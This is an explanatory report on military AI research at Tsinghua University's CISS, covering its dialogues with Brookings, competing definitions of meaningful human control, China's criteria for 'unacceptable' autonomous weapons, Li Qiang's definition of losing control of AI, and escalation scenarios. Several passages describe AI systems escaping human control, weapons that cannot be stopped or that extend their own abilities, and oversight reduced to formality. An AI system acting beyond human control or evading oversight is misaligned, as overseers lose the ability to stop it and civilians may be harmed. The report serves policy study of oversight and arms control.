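# Research on Military Artificial Intelligence at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy

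## What is CISS, and who does its research on military AI?

The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It was founded on 7 November 2018 to study international security in general, and since 2019 it has run a project on artificial intelligence, much of it about military uses. The project's members hold unofficial talks with American and European specialists. They publish in Chinese and English on autonomous weapons, software that advises commanders, how a clash between China and the United States might escalate, and AI in the control of nuclear weapons. Many of them hold posts at other universities, so the opinions in CISS publications are usually those of the individual writer and only sometimes those of the center.

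Fu Ying, the founding chair, had been a vice foreign minister, ambassador to the United Kingdom, Australia and the Philippines, and chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. The current director, Da Wei, specializes in relations with the United States. According to his CISS staff profile, *DA Wei*, he worked for more than two decades at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a government research institute, and came to Tsinghua in January 2021. CISS lists his deputies as Chen Qi, Liu Feng and Xiao Qian. Xiao is the most visible of the three in the AI work and is also vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance.

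### Some terms

CISS holds Track II talks. *Topics for Track IIs*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines Track II diplomacy as informal, unofficial contact between private citizens or groups; Track I is diplomacy between governments. In practice, Track II participants are often retired officials and officers, along with academics who advise their governments.

"Intelligentization" is the Chinese term for building AI into military equipment, command and operations. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, an essay collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), Qi Haotian of Peking University notes that President Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for faster intelligentization. Qi connects it with the targets for China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to achieve basic modernization by 2035 and "world-class"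 status by mid-century. One product of intelligentization is the AI decision-support system, software that analyses information and recommends actions to a commander but does not itself use force.

NC3, or nuclear command, control and communications, consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures through which leaders receive warning of an attack and order or restrain their own nuclear forces. Strategic stability means that no side has an incentive to strike first, especially with nuclear weapons.

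### Fourteen rounds with Brookings

In a Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Xiao described how the American dialogue began. In July 2019 CISS hosted a session on AI governance at an international forum. Afterwards visitors from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, asked Fu Ying whether China and the United States could have their own dialogue on AI and national security. Chris Meserole, who was then at Brookings and helped to start the talks, said the Americans wanted them because people in both capitals were talking of an AI arms race, the Go-playing program AlphaGo had shown how fast the technology was moving, and the two governments barely communicated on the subject. He also had in mind the precedent of norms against nuclear proliferation, which, on his reading, first emerged bilaterally and then spread to other countries.

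The first round took place in Beijing in October 2019, the second in Munich in February 2020 and the third online in October 2020. Fu and John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who was then president of Brookings, helped lead them. The two teams kept their discussions and findings confidential until December 2020, when Fu and Allen described the talks in a pair of essays, *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020), and reported some agreement on human oversight of weapons. In *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, a Chinese CISS report on the militarization of AI, Zhu Rongsheng (朱荣生, 2021) counts five rounds "since June 2019". Nearly every other account gives October, and if Brookings first raised the idea in July, as Xiao remembers, the first meeting cannot have been in June.

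During the pandemic the teams met by video, including for the fifth round on 30 October 2021, which CISS says more than 20 people attended. By February 2024 they had completed nine rounds and agreed on two working groups, one for terminology and one for scenarios, according to CISS's *Interim Report* (2024) on the dialogue. The twelfth round was in Munich on 13–14 February 2025 and the thirteenth in Dubai that November. CISS (2026) counted over 40 people at the fourteenth, held in Munich again on 11–12 February 2026. The teams also held a smaller meeting in Geneva in June 2026, between rounds.

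The experts' agenda has widened, and military AI is now one part of it. In 2019 and 2020 they discussed which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons, how much human oversight an attack needs, and what data may be used for training. By the fourteenth round they were spending much of their time on AI systems that escape human control and on terrorists or hackers who misuse AI. They also discussed nuclear and biological risks.

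According to participants, each side circulated memos before the early rounds, including accounts of how AI systems fail. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, brought scenarios, which were simple hypotheticals at first and later games that put Chinese and American players on the same team. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had suffered the accident. Sometimes the Chinese side supplied the scenarios, and Schneider found the difference between the two sides' choices informative because it showed what each considered most dangerous.

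The money came from outside both countries' governments. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* lists the funders as the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest.

CISS has a second, newer series of talks with European experts. It held four rounds in 2024 and 2025 with its partner, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a conflict-mediation organization in Geneva. The second was on 13 May 2024, the third in Seoul that September, and the fourth in Munich on 12 February 2025, the day before the twelfth round with Brookings opened there. These talks focused more narrowly on decision-support systems, AI-enabled weapons and unintended escalation. CISS (2026) reported that a fifth round, on 10 February 2026, turned to the misuse of AI by non-state actors.

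### What the project publishes, and who writes it

The output is mixed. There are research reports in Chinese, articles in journals and the press, short summaries of dialogues and collections of signed essays. The most unusual items are the parallel glossaries, for which the Chinese and American teams each define the same terms and publish the results without forcing them into one text. The main publications that bear on military AI are these:

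- December 2020: the paired essays by Fu and Allen, in the magazine *Noema*.
- December 2021: the report by Zhu on the risks of militarized AI and on cooperation with the United States.
- April 2024: the interim report by CISS on the first nine rounds with Brookings.
- August 2024: the first Chinese glossary, CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), with 26 numbered entries.
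- March 2025: CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), on nine terms.
- January 2026: a further glossary text on "loss of control", in the publications list of CISS.
- April 2026: CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), on the four China–Europe rounds.
- June 2026: the five essays by Xiao and colleagues.

The 2024 glossary is the best evidence of who does the research, because CISS named all 14 members of the group behind it. Seven were CISS staff, ranging from two deputy directors to research assistants. Two were serving professors at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology: Zhu Qichao, who directs its institute for defense technology and strategic studies, and Xie Haibin, from its college of intelligence science. Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling are retired senior colonels who used to work at the PLA's National Defense University. The other three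 were civilian academics: Li Qiang, a specialist in military law at China University of Political Science and Law; Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai, who is also a nonresident fellow of CISS; and Qi Haotian.

The team for the whole dialogue is larger. In 2025, Xiao spoke of a pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts, not all of whom come to every meeting. The interim report of April 2024 names 17 people, including a nuclear specialist at Tsinghua and a researcher on human–computer interaction, and also mentions "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". The 17 do not include either of the two defense-university professors, although both are named in the glossary from a few months later. CISS has remained in contact with military institutions since then. Experts from the National Defense University came to its forum on frontier AI in May 2026, and researchers from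 the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences attended its seminar on military AI risk in July (CISS, 2026).

Some of the authors have direct experience of the Chinese military, which is rare in work that outsiders can read. They still may not know what the PLA is building, or may not be allowed to write about it.

### How independent is it?

CISS is close to the Chinese state. A deputy secretary of Tsinghua's Communist Party committee heads its management committee, but Party oversight of this kind is normal at Chinese universities. Its work for government ministries is better evidence. In its own description of the AI project, CISS states that it takes on research for the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Finance. The Foreign Ministry also represents China in international talks on military AI. Tsinghua credits Da Wei with "hundreds of policy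 papers" for the Chinese government. Officials also appear at the center's events. A vice minister from the Party's International Department gave the keynote at a CISS forum supported by CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation.

The closeness was visible in June 2026 at United Nations consultations on military AI in Geneva, where Xiao's presentation on basic concepts drew on Chinese policy documents and official positions. CISS (2026) reported that during the same visit, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, briefed the delegation on the government's views and encouraged its academic work.

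The publications also use a lot of official language. The glossary group reproduced the Chinese government's 2022 working paper to the United Nations for its entry on autonomous weapons, and relied partly on the PLA's dictionary of military terms for "weapons". This is weaker evidence of dependence than it looks, because the two teams had agreed to build their glossaries from official and authoritative documents, and the Americans did the same with theirs. The group wrote its own definition where no official Chinese term existed, and said so. For instance, it introduced "meaningful human control" as a scholars' concept and gave only "our understanding" of it.

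Scholars have more room to depart from official positions in signed essays. In the 2026 collection, Qi repeats China's stated position that it does not seek an AI arms race, but argues that neither country is likely to hold back. Qi also argues that the rivalry is worse than an ordinary security dilemma (the spiral in which one state's defensive steps alarm another) because both sides want to change the balance in their own favor. Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow, calls a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and suggests weighing the possible benefits, which goes somewhat beyond the principle that humans must control nuclear weapons. The scholars also disagree with one another in public. At the Brookings webinar, Lu doubted that current methods would lead to AI that matches human abilities in all areas, and Xiao replied that some Chinese scientists firmly believe it is coming.

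Criticism of China's own military programs is hard to find. Zhu lists four ways AI deepens the security dilemma between China and the United States. One is the speed of automated combat, and the other three are American failings: putting AI on dangerous offensive platforms, misreading Chinese intentions and cutting technological ties without a proper policy. None of the five essays of 2026 names a Chinese weapons program as a source of danger. The most reasonable reading is that CISS authors have some freedom to analyse, but that it stops well short of judging what the PLA is doing.

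### What the American participants say

The Americans make modest claims for the dialogue. When a journalist asked the 2025 panel how the two militaries' approaches to AI differ, nobody answered at first. Schneider then said that no one in the dialogue could speak for either side's armed forces. She added that the exchange had been lopsided because the United States had published its policies on military AI, while "we're still waiting" for similar public statements from China. China had by then submitted position papers on military AI to the United Nations, but these are diplomatic documents with little about how the PLA itself must develop and use the technology.

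Meserole thought the early memos on AI failures were among the most useful things the teams did. If each side believes the other does not understand how AI fails, each has a reason to cut corners on safety and rush its systems into service. Seeing the other side's analysis in writing removed that reason. He also credited the secrecy of the first years, and the dinners and side conversations that helped participants get to know each other well enough before the pandemic to keep talking through it. Colin Kahl, a former US undersecretary of defense who heads the American delegation, pointed to a larger result, that the teams had agreed on human control of nuclear launch decisions before Xi and President Biden endorsed that principle in November 2024. The timing is consistent with the talks having influenced the endorsement but does not prove it, and everyone who claims such influence took part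 in the talks.

Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a July podcast, gives the fullest account of the obstacles. In it, Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center, talked with R. David Edelman, another member of the American team. Edelman thinks the dialogue rests on mutual interest, without mutual trust. The wider political relationship keeps disrupting the talks. Xiao had made the same complaint from the Chinese side, saying that the talks grew harder with each new set of American sanctions. Hass described progress as uneven, with whole meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden steps forward. He has also met considerable skepticism, inside and outside government, about whether such talks matter.

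Edelman answered that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies, and that outsiders can try out ideas that governments can later disown. He did not think Track II could ever have more access than Track I.

The two governments held official talks on AI once under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, and Hass called that meeting "shambolic" because the sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Xi and President Trump agreed in May 2026 to restart the talks. By then, as Xiao (2026) pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, two years had passed without an official AI dialogue, during which the CISS and Brookings teams had met for at least three full rounds.

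## What do CISS scholars mean by human control of weapons?

Fu Ying gave the project's first public answer in December 2020, in her half of the paired essays with John Allen. She preferred to make AI-enabled weapons comply with existing international law rather than impose the blanket ban that some experts at the time wanted on weapons that find and kill people by themselves. She thought a ban was unachievable because governments would struggle to agree on it, any negotiations would drag on, and AI was advancing so quickly that its military use was "all but inevitable".

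That law requires judgments that Fu did not trust machines to make, such as whether an attack is necessary and proportionate. The Chinese experts therefore wanted commanders to keep the initiative and wanted the two countries to set a threshold for human involvement. To find that threshold, they proposed sorting weapons into five levels: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated.

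The names of the five levels resemble those on the scale carmakers use for self-driving. Fu did not explain what a weapon at each level could do, or at which level a person would have to step in. A single scale may also be unsuitable, because one drone might fly its whole route unaided but need permission to fire, while another might need a pilot to reach the battlefield but then choose its own target. The five levels do not appear in the 2024 glossary.

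By early 2026 there was still no treaty on autonomous weapons. In a CISS report of January 2023, Zhu, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Su Shi tried to explain why governments could not agree, drawing on 21 interviews with national delegates and six meetings of the United Nations expert group that they observed. They found two camps and placed China in neither. The United States and its allies favored voluntary "good practices" and at first preferred the phrase "human judgment" to "human control", while a group of 13 developing countries wanted a binding ban. Zhu and his co-authors traced the split to differences in weapons research, in the number of experts a country can send to Geneva, and in experience of being a testing ground for other countries' weapons. They thought a new treaty was possible but doubted that it would contain strict requirements for human control.

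That March, in a second report, Zhu and Su noticed that officials at a summit in the Netherlands were talking less about which equipment to restrict and more about how armed forces should behave. They thought one likely reason was that nobody had defined the equipment clearly enough to control it.

### Two standards in one glossary

The CISS glossary group worked on that problem, but its 2024 text contains two different standards of human control.

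The looser one is "controllability", which the group also calls "human control". It requires people to be able to direct, supervise, evaluate, suspend or terminate what an AI system does, and to remain responsible for it. An operator who watches a weapon and has a working stop button would probably meet this standard. The entry on "intelligent weapons" sets a similar standard. CISS describes these as weapons with enough AI, sensors and automation to make some decisions and to recognize, track and attack targets, and says people should keep the "necessary capability to intervene" as the weapons become more autonomous.

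The stricter standard, "meaningful human control", requires more than a stop button. A person must confirm the weapon's work at critical points, such as verifying the target, targeting it and carrying out the strike. The Chinese original is a little firmer than the English because it requires humans to make the *final* confirmation (最后确认). It also uses an unusual term for the concept, 有目的的人类控制, literally "purposeful human control".

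It is hard to tell which standard applies to an actual attack. The group breaks an attack down into a "chain of decision" with six parts:

1. Target identification: the AI system uses sensor data to work out what the target is and whether it is friend or foe.
2. Target confirmation: the AI system checks that result, and also checks that the target is lawful under the laws of war and the rules of engagement.
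3. Operation authorization: the AI system receives authority to act within set limits, under human supervision.
4. Decision confirmation: "a series of processes and mechanisms" serves to review the AI system's decision for legality, feasibility and risk.
5. Task termination: the task ends, for example because it has succeeded, has run out of resources or has become pointless.
6. Task reset: the task starts again, perhaps with new conditions or objectives.

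Surprisingly, in both languages the second step has the AI system check whether the target is lawful. The group does not say who grants the authority in the third step or who carries out the review in the fourth. Someone could therefore follow this entry and design an attack in which no person confirms any target, even though the entry on meaningful human control requires a person in at least two places. The group may have meant a human check to be added to the machine's, but it did not say so.

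The American list for the same entry does not settle the matter either. The Brookings team took its steps from Pentagon targeting doctrine, which covers developing, acquiring, identifying and validating targets, and none of its definitions mentions AI.

The two teams' definitions of the main terms compare as follows:

| Term | CISS | Brookings |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | No short definition; the entry quotes China's 2022 paper to the United Nations, which divides such weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" | A weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it |
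| Meaningful human control | Humans confirm at critical points, including target verification and just before a strike | Humans make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough to ensure that its use is lawful; designers have tested it and operators have had training |

Brookings (2024) took its first definition from Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, and its second from a primer by the scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. The American account of meaningful human control is mostly about the quality of a decision, so a well-informed operator might satisfy it with a single decision at launch. The Chinese account is about timing and is stricter on this point, because it requires a person to come back into the process shortly before the weapon strikes. Neither definition binds an army. The Pentagon itself requires "appropriate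 levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what that means in practice depends heavily on how "appropriate" is interpreted.

Other governments have not settled these terms either. In *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found little clarity about what states mean by human control, or by a human "in" or "on" the loop.

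### The "unacceptable" weapon

For autonomous weapons the CISS group relied on China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). China submitted it to the expert group that works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. An "unacceptable" system has five traits:

- Lethality: its payload and means are sufficient to kill.
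- Full autonomy: no human intervenes in the task or controls it at any point.
- Irreversibility: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- Indiscriminate killing: it attacks regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and extends its own abilities beyond what humans expected.

"Irreversibility" is a poor translation of 无法终止性 in the CISS text. The Chinese term means that the weapon cannot be stopped, not that its damage is permanent.

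China proposed that governments consider a treaty ban on weapons with "all of the five characteristics", modeled on the ban on blinding lasers. An "acceptable" weapon can be highly autonomous but must always be under human control. People must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must be able to comply with humanitarian law, including the rules on telling soldiers from civilians and avoiding excessive harm. China wanted countries to regulate these weapons in tiers and each government to choose its own measures.

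Suppose an operator sends a loitering munition to destroy air-defense radars. A loitering munition is a small drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. This one selects a radar and attacks it without human approval, but the operator can recall it until it dives.

Under the American glossary, this drone is an autonomous weapon even though its operator can recall it. It is not "unacceptable" under the Chinese criteria, because the operator can stop it, it attacks only radars and it does not learn. It may be "acceptable" if recall counts as human control and the drone can distinguish radars reliably. But it lacks meaningful human control as CISS describes it, because no person confirms the radar before the strike. Whether it passes the American test of meaningful human control depends on how much the operator knew at launch and how well the designers had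 tested the drone.

Suppose an enemy then jams the radio link. The operator can no longer recall the drone, so it fails the condition for an acceptable weapon. But it still attacks only radars and does not learn, so it does not count as unacceptable either. The working paper does not provide for weapons that fall between the two classes, and there could be many.

Critics have focused on how little China would ban. Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that requiring all five traits together leaves out many weapons that could still break humanitarian law, for instance by failing to tell civilians from combatants in a crowded area. He adds that many of these weapons are of kinds China is developing. The legal and security site *Lawfare* had objected to the same five traits in an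 earlier Chinese position paper, which used them to describe lethal autonomous weapons in general. It warned that a ban on such weapons might be symbolic while implicitly legitimizing others.

The criticism is persuasive. A weapon that attacks regardless of its target already violates the law of war, and few commanders would want one they could not stop. The fifth trait narrows the class further, because a machine that killed everyone in its path would fall outside the ban if it could not learn. China wrote that the traits of an unacceptable weapon are "not limited to" these five, but a weapon must have every trait to be banned, so adding more would only narrow the ban.

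The CISS glossary reproduces China's defense of its approach. China argues that an attack has several stages, from observation to action, and that autonomy in some of them does not necessarily lead to indiscriminate killing. It says a general ban could therefore damage countries' "legitimate defense capabilities" and their peaceful use of the same technology. This is a reasonable objection to banning all autonomy in weapons, but it does not explain why governments should prohibit only weapons that have all five traits. They could, for example, ban weapons that nobody can stop and still allow reconnaissance drones.

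Like other large military powers, China wants to keep its options open. In November 2025, 156 states backed a UN resolution urging completion of the groundwork for a treaty. China abstained, while the United States and Russia voted against. That month, China (2025) told members of the weapons convention that it actively supported all work under that convention. Mako expects China's position to change little. China says it will support a binding agreement once conditions are ripe, which means after states have agreed on definitions they have been arguing about for years.

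### In, on or out of the loop

Sun Chenghao, who belonged to the glossary group, has since proposed that the amount of human control should depend on the task. He made the proposal in his response to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint paper by members of the two delegations. Sun uses three common categories. A human in the loop must approve each action, a human on the loop supervises and can intervene, and a human out of the loop has no part in the operation once the system is running.

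Sun wants a human in or on the loop for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations. He thinks some surveillance and logistics systems could gradually move to running without one, because speed is useful there and a mistake does not directly kill anyone. For those systems, he would rely on testing, proof of reliability, and records that let investigators trace what the system did.

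Sun's approach is more practical than a single rule for every system, but it has two weaknesses. For lethal targeting, Sun accepts human supervision alone, which is less than the glossary's idea of meaningful human control, under which a person confirms the target before the strike. He also treats surveillance as separate from killing, although the two are often connected. If software misidentifies a bus as a missile launcher and passes the result to a strike unit, the fatal error occurs in the surveillance system.

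Sun's best point is that human control can exist only on paper. He writes that in many systems that officially have a human in or on the loop, the person's role is often "reduced to formal approval or symbolic oversight", with little real chance to intervene. He wants states to be able to demonstrate that control is genuine. He does not specify how, but his suggestion of keeping detailed logs of AI errors would help. If operators approved nearly every recommendation, including those later logged as errors, that would be good evidence that they were not exercising real control.

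*China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) similarly argues that governing AI's role in decisions at the highest level involves more than "controlling the button", because AI enters at many places in a network of people and machines. Zhu and his co-authors had already worried that commanders would come to depend on machine advice, and that in very fast combat the great powers would hand more of the decision to fire to machines. In all these cases, a human could approve every attack and still have little influence over what happened.

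### Li Qiang on losing control

In December 2025, Li Qiang, the military lawyer in the glossary group, defined what it means to lose control of AI, having found no established Chinese definition. Li wrote in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) that control is lost if an AI system fails to operate in line with the objectives humans intended, or if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

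Either half of Li's definition is sufficient, so the definition is broad. If a drone's software mistakes an ambulance for a tank and the drone attacks it, that is a loss of control even if an operator could have stopped the attack. If jamming cuts a drone's radio link, that is also a loss of control, even if the drone then does exactly what its operator wanted. The Brookings definition covers only the second kind of case, in which humans cannot direct or oversee the system. Li's definition usefully includes failures that a supervisor could have stopped but did not notice, but it also makes almost any serious malfunction a loss of control. Li also includes extremists' use of AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, although the AI may be doing just what its users ask.

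Li then suggests borrowing two tests that international courts developed to decide when a state is responsible for fighters who are not part of its own forces. The International Court of Justice set out the "effective control" test in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States over the Contra rebels. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted the looser "overall control" test in 1999.

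Li writes that a state has overall control of an armed group if it funds, trains or equips the group and also helps organize, coordinate or plan its military actions. Effective control requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the particular act. (The International Court's version is somewhat wider, and requires that the state controlled the operation in which the violation took place.) Li proposes replacing the armed group with "the AI system" and applying both tests by analogy.

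The analogy at first gives a clear result for the loitering munition. The army that bought the drone, programmed it and planned its mission has overall control, but it probably lacks effective control in Li's sense because nobody ordered the attack on that particular radar. So the two tests draw a rough but useful distinction between control over a system's general operation and control over each strike.

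But the analogy does not work well as a test for loss of control. Under Li's wording, an army that builds and deploys a weapon would still have overall control of it after it had begun attacking the wrong people. Effective control has the opposite problem, since a weapon that chooses its own targets would fail the test even when it was working perfectly. Neither test depends on whether anyone could have intervened in time, which is half of Li's definition. Courts use the tests to decide whether the acts of rebels, who make their own choices, count as the state's. That question seldom arises with weapons, because when a country's own soldiers launch a drone, the country is responsible for that use of force regardless of either test. The comparison might be more helpful for future AI agents that pursue goals over long periods and choose their own methods.

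### What the Chinese military is asking for

None of these definitions shows what the PLA does in practice, but two studies from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) give some indirect evidence.

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defense industry wrote another 16. Many of the writers distrusted systems they could not explain, predict or control. They feared that such systems might start or escalate a war, or kill civilians or their own side's troops. Some pointed out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. These articles were for a domestic audience, so the concern for control in CISS publications is not just something Chinese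 scholars say to foreigners.

A weapon is "acceptable" to China only if people can suspend it at any time. That requires a working connection, but in the same articles the Chinese experts expected enemies to jam the links to drones and noted that long-range communication with underwater vehicles is difficult or impossible. Some wanted better networks, while others wanted more autonomy so that the machines could carry on without a link, which would make the weapons more useful in a war but remove the means of stopping them.

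The newer study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, is about purchasing. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and examined a large part of them by hand. The PLA wanted decision-support systems for all levels of command, and software to find and track targets on land, at sea, underwater and in space. Most of the targeting requests dealt with finding, locating and tracking targets, which come before anyone decides to attack. Some dealt with steps closer to the strike itself, such as helping missiles pick out targets from background clutter or improving the homing of torpedoes.

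One request was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. CSET does not report how many people would operate it or whether the aircraft would carry weapons. If one person supervised 80 armed drones, and each drone found a possible target every ten minutes, that person would have on average seven and a half seconds to approve or reject each target, which is hardly enough time to check whether it was lawful.

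CSET also reports that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. If so, the officers meant to check the software's advice may be those whose judgment their superiors trust least. That would make the formal approval Sun describes more likely, although the requests do not prove that it happens.

This evidence has considerable limits. The requests are public, so they leave out classified work, and many are for small projects, due in three to six months, that look like experiments. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons and mostly excluded robotics and autonomous vehicles from the study, so we can infer very little from the absence of an order for a fully autonomous weapon. They also could not establish which projects succeeded or whether any unit adopted the results. Most importantly, a request for targeting software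 does not show who has to approve a strike, how long that person has to decide, or what happens to an officer who disagrees with the software's output.

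## How do CISS scholars think military AI could start or widen a war?

The CISS authors care about human control partly because they fear a machine's mistake could draw China and the United States into a war neither wanted. Several of them start from the security dilemma, which the American political scientist John Herz traced to uncertainty in 1950. A state may arm only for defense, but its rival cannot be sure of that and arms too.

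In his 2021 report, Zhu wrote that the spiral gets worse when a state buys offensive weapons, or takes a hard line because it has misjudged its rival's intentions. He noticed that the experienced soldiers and diplomats at the talks with Brookings were, to varying degrees, worried that the two countries would stumble into a conflict, although the security dilemma was not the main subject of the talks.

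In a joint paper with Sisson, Kahl and Sun, which Brookings published sometime between July 2025 and April 2026, Xiao argues more broadly that the competition over AI meets most of Herz's conditions. No binding treaty governs the technology, and the United States and China do not trust each other. Washington saw China's industrial plans and high-tech investment as a challenge to American leadership and responded with export controls and investment screening, which Beijing saw as an attempt to hold back China's development.

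Xiao's account of mutual suspicion is fairly balanced, but almost all of it is about trade and technology. Xiao does not explain how a dispute over chips would lead to fighting. Zhu comes closer to explaining this.

### How a clash could get out of hand

Zhu worries most about speed. Military planners often describe combat as a cycle in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. Zhu cites a 2020 article in which John Allen and Darrell West warned that AI would shorten this cycle until reactions were almost instant, which could make a standoff in the South China Sea unmanageable. A country that fears being too slow will rely more on machines, and its rival then has to do the same, until the crisis moves faster than people can follow.

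Zhu's most concrete evidence is a wargame that the American research organization RAND published in January 2020. By Zhu's account, RAND simulated a confrontation in which China and the United States had deployed large numbers of unmanned systems in East Asia. The two sides communicated poorly, the fighting moved very fast, and they lost control of the crisis, which ended in a limited war. Zhu does not say how much each factor contributed, although a hotline would help only with the poor communication. A wargame can also show how such a war might begin without showing how likely it is.

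Zhu describes three other dangers:

- **Misread intentions:** AI may help an army win by surprise, but an army that relies on surprise is harder for others to read. Leaders who overestimate their technology may also be too willing to make a show of force.
- **Technical failure:** Biased training data can lead a system to give commanders bad advice. Zhu reports the counterargument that armies are conservative and will avoid unreliable technology, and the reply that they are already using AI.
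- **Diffusion:** At least 90 countries and non-state groups had unarmed drones, according to a 2017 study that Zhu cites. He also mentions the Islamic State's drone attacks in Iraq in 2016 and the attack on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in 2018. These examples show how quickly drones spread, but they say little about AI.

Apart from speed, all the causes Zhu lists are American failings. His examples include the Air Force's use of AI to improve targeting by the F-35 fighter and the B-2 bomber. He also cites Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who said the United States would not let machines decide to kill but might have to reconsider if China or Russia did.

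Work's remark is a good example of a security dilemma, but Chinese planners could say the same about the United States. Zhu does not ask what the PLA might be doing to alarm Americans, so he describes only one side of the spiral and makes American alarm look like a misunderstanding. The PLA's later requests for software to find and track targets at sea and in space suggest that some of the alarm has a basis.

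### Safety or advantage?

Zhu's and Xiao's proposals for correcting misperceptions would achieve less if both countries want advantage as well as safety, as Qi argues in the 2026 essay. Two countries that want only safety can calm each other by showing that they do not plan to attack. If each also wants an advantage, better information may confirm what the other feared. Even then, both countries would still have good reason to prevent an accidental war.

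However, they may not agree on which accidents to worry about. In a 2025 journal article, *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), Qi argued that when countries disagree about how serious a risk is, they cooperate less readily and take unequal safety measures. The experts therefore have a practical reason to compare their lists of dangers.

Qi also thinks the danger grows with the level of command. At the tactical level, AI processes intelligence faster, makes drones more autonomous and shortens the time between spotting a target and firing at it. Qi considers these uses fairly limited in scope, though an accident could still spread. At the theater level, where commanders direct forces across a region, software combines intelligence from many sources and helps distribute firepower among the services. Qi fears that events at this level could move too fast for commanders, or that the technology could "seduce"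 them, quickly turning an isolated incident into a confrontation that is hard to contain.

The argument is plausible, though Qi offers no case from a real operation or exercise. A drone that misidentifies a ship puts one crew in danger, but many commanders may act on the same error if it enters a picture shared by every unit in the region.

### Sisson's four phases

Sisson, a Brookings scholar, proposed a simple model of how an AI-related crisis between states develops. It has four phases:

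1. Initiation: an AI system fails, or a government uses one in a provocative or dangerous way, whether or not it realizes this.
2. Action: the ship, drone or other platform does something that another state can observe.
3. Effect: the action harms people, infrastructure, military forces or the environment.
4. Response: the harmed state limits the damage, engages the forces it holds responsible, or retaliates.

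If the harmed state uses AI in its response, a second failure can start the cycle again. Sisson distinguishes among errors that engineers can identify, errors they cannot, and natural interference with signals. Among government uses, she separates deliberate attempts to disrupt or destroy a system's functioning from accidental or unauthorized uses.

Two governments cannot deal with every possible cause at once, so Sisson suggests three ways to rank them. They could multiply the probability of each event by its seriousness, count the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system could cause a crisis, or start with the systems that are closest to military use. She sees no reason to expect one method to work better than the others.

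Sun objects to the first, arguing that nobody can calculate the probabilities because there is too little data on real failures of military AI. Sisson concedes that no accepted method exists. Errors in these probabilities can change which failure seems more urgent. Suppose one type of failure has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year and would kill 200 people, while another has a 1 in 100,000 chance and would kill a million. The expected deaths per year are 2 and 10, so the second failure seems more urgent. But if the true chance of the second is 1 in a million, its expected deaths fall to 1 and the order reverses. Experts guessing at such rare events could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

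Sun finds problems with the other methods too. Nobody can foresee every scenario, and ranking technologies by readiness may miss an immature one that suddenly comes into use. He proposes a hybrid in which governments give priority to systems that are nearly ready and keep watching the newer ones. This is sensible, but it leaves open how they should divide their attention between a likely minor accident and an unlikely disaster. The error logs that Sun recommends could eventually supply some of the missing data, if armies were willing to share records of their failures.

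Kahl raised a more basic difficulty, which he calls a "double-distinguishability problem". The same AI software may run on civilian and military networks, and an outsider can hardly tell a military drone or satellite that uses AI from one that does not. Inspectors would need to examine a system so closely that they might learn how to defeat it, and neither government is likely to allow that. Kahl therefore prefers steps that do not depend on inspection, such as exchanging documents about how each side tests its systems, or giving notice of exercises with drone swarms.

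### A fishing boat mistaken for a warship

The experts in the China–Europe talks discussed a case that fits Sisson's model well, in which a military decision-support system misidentifies a civilian vessel and the agencies and countries involved have no standard way to communicate about it. CISS wrote in English that such failures could "potentially escalate tensions". In Chinese, it gave a stronger warning of direct escalation and a threat to maritime security worldwide.

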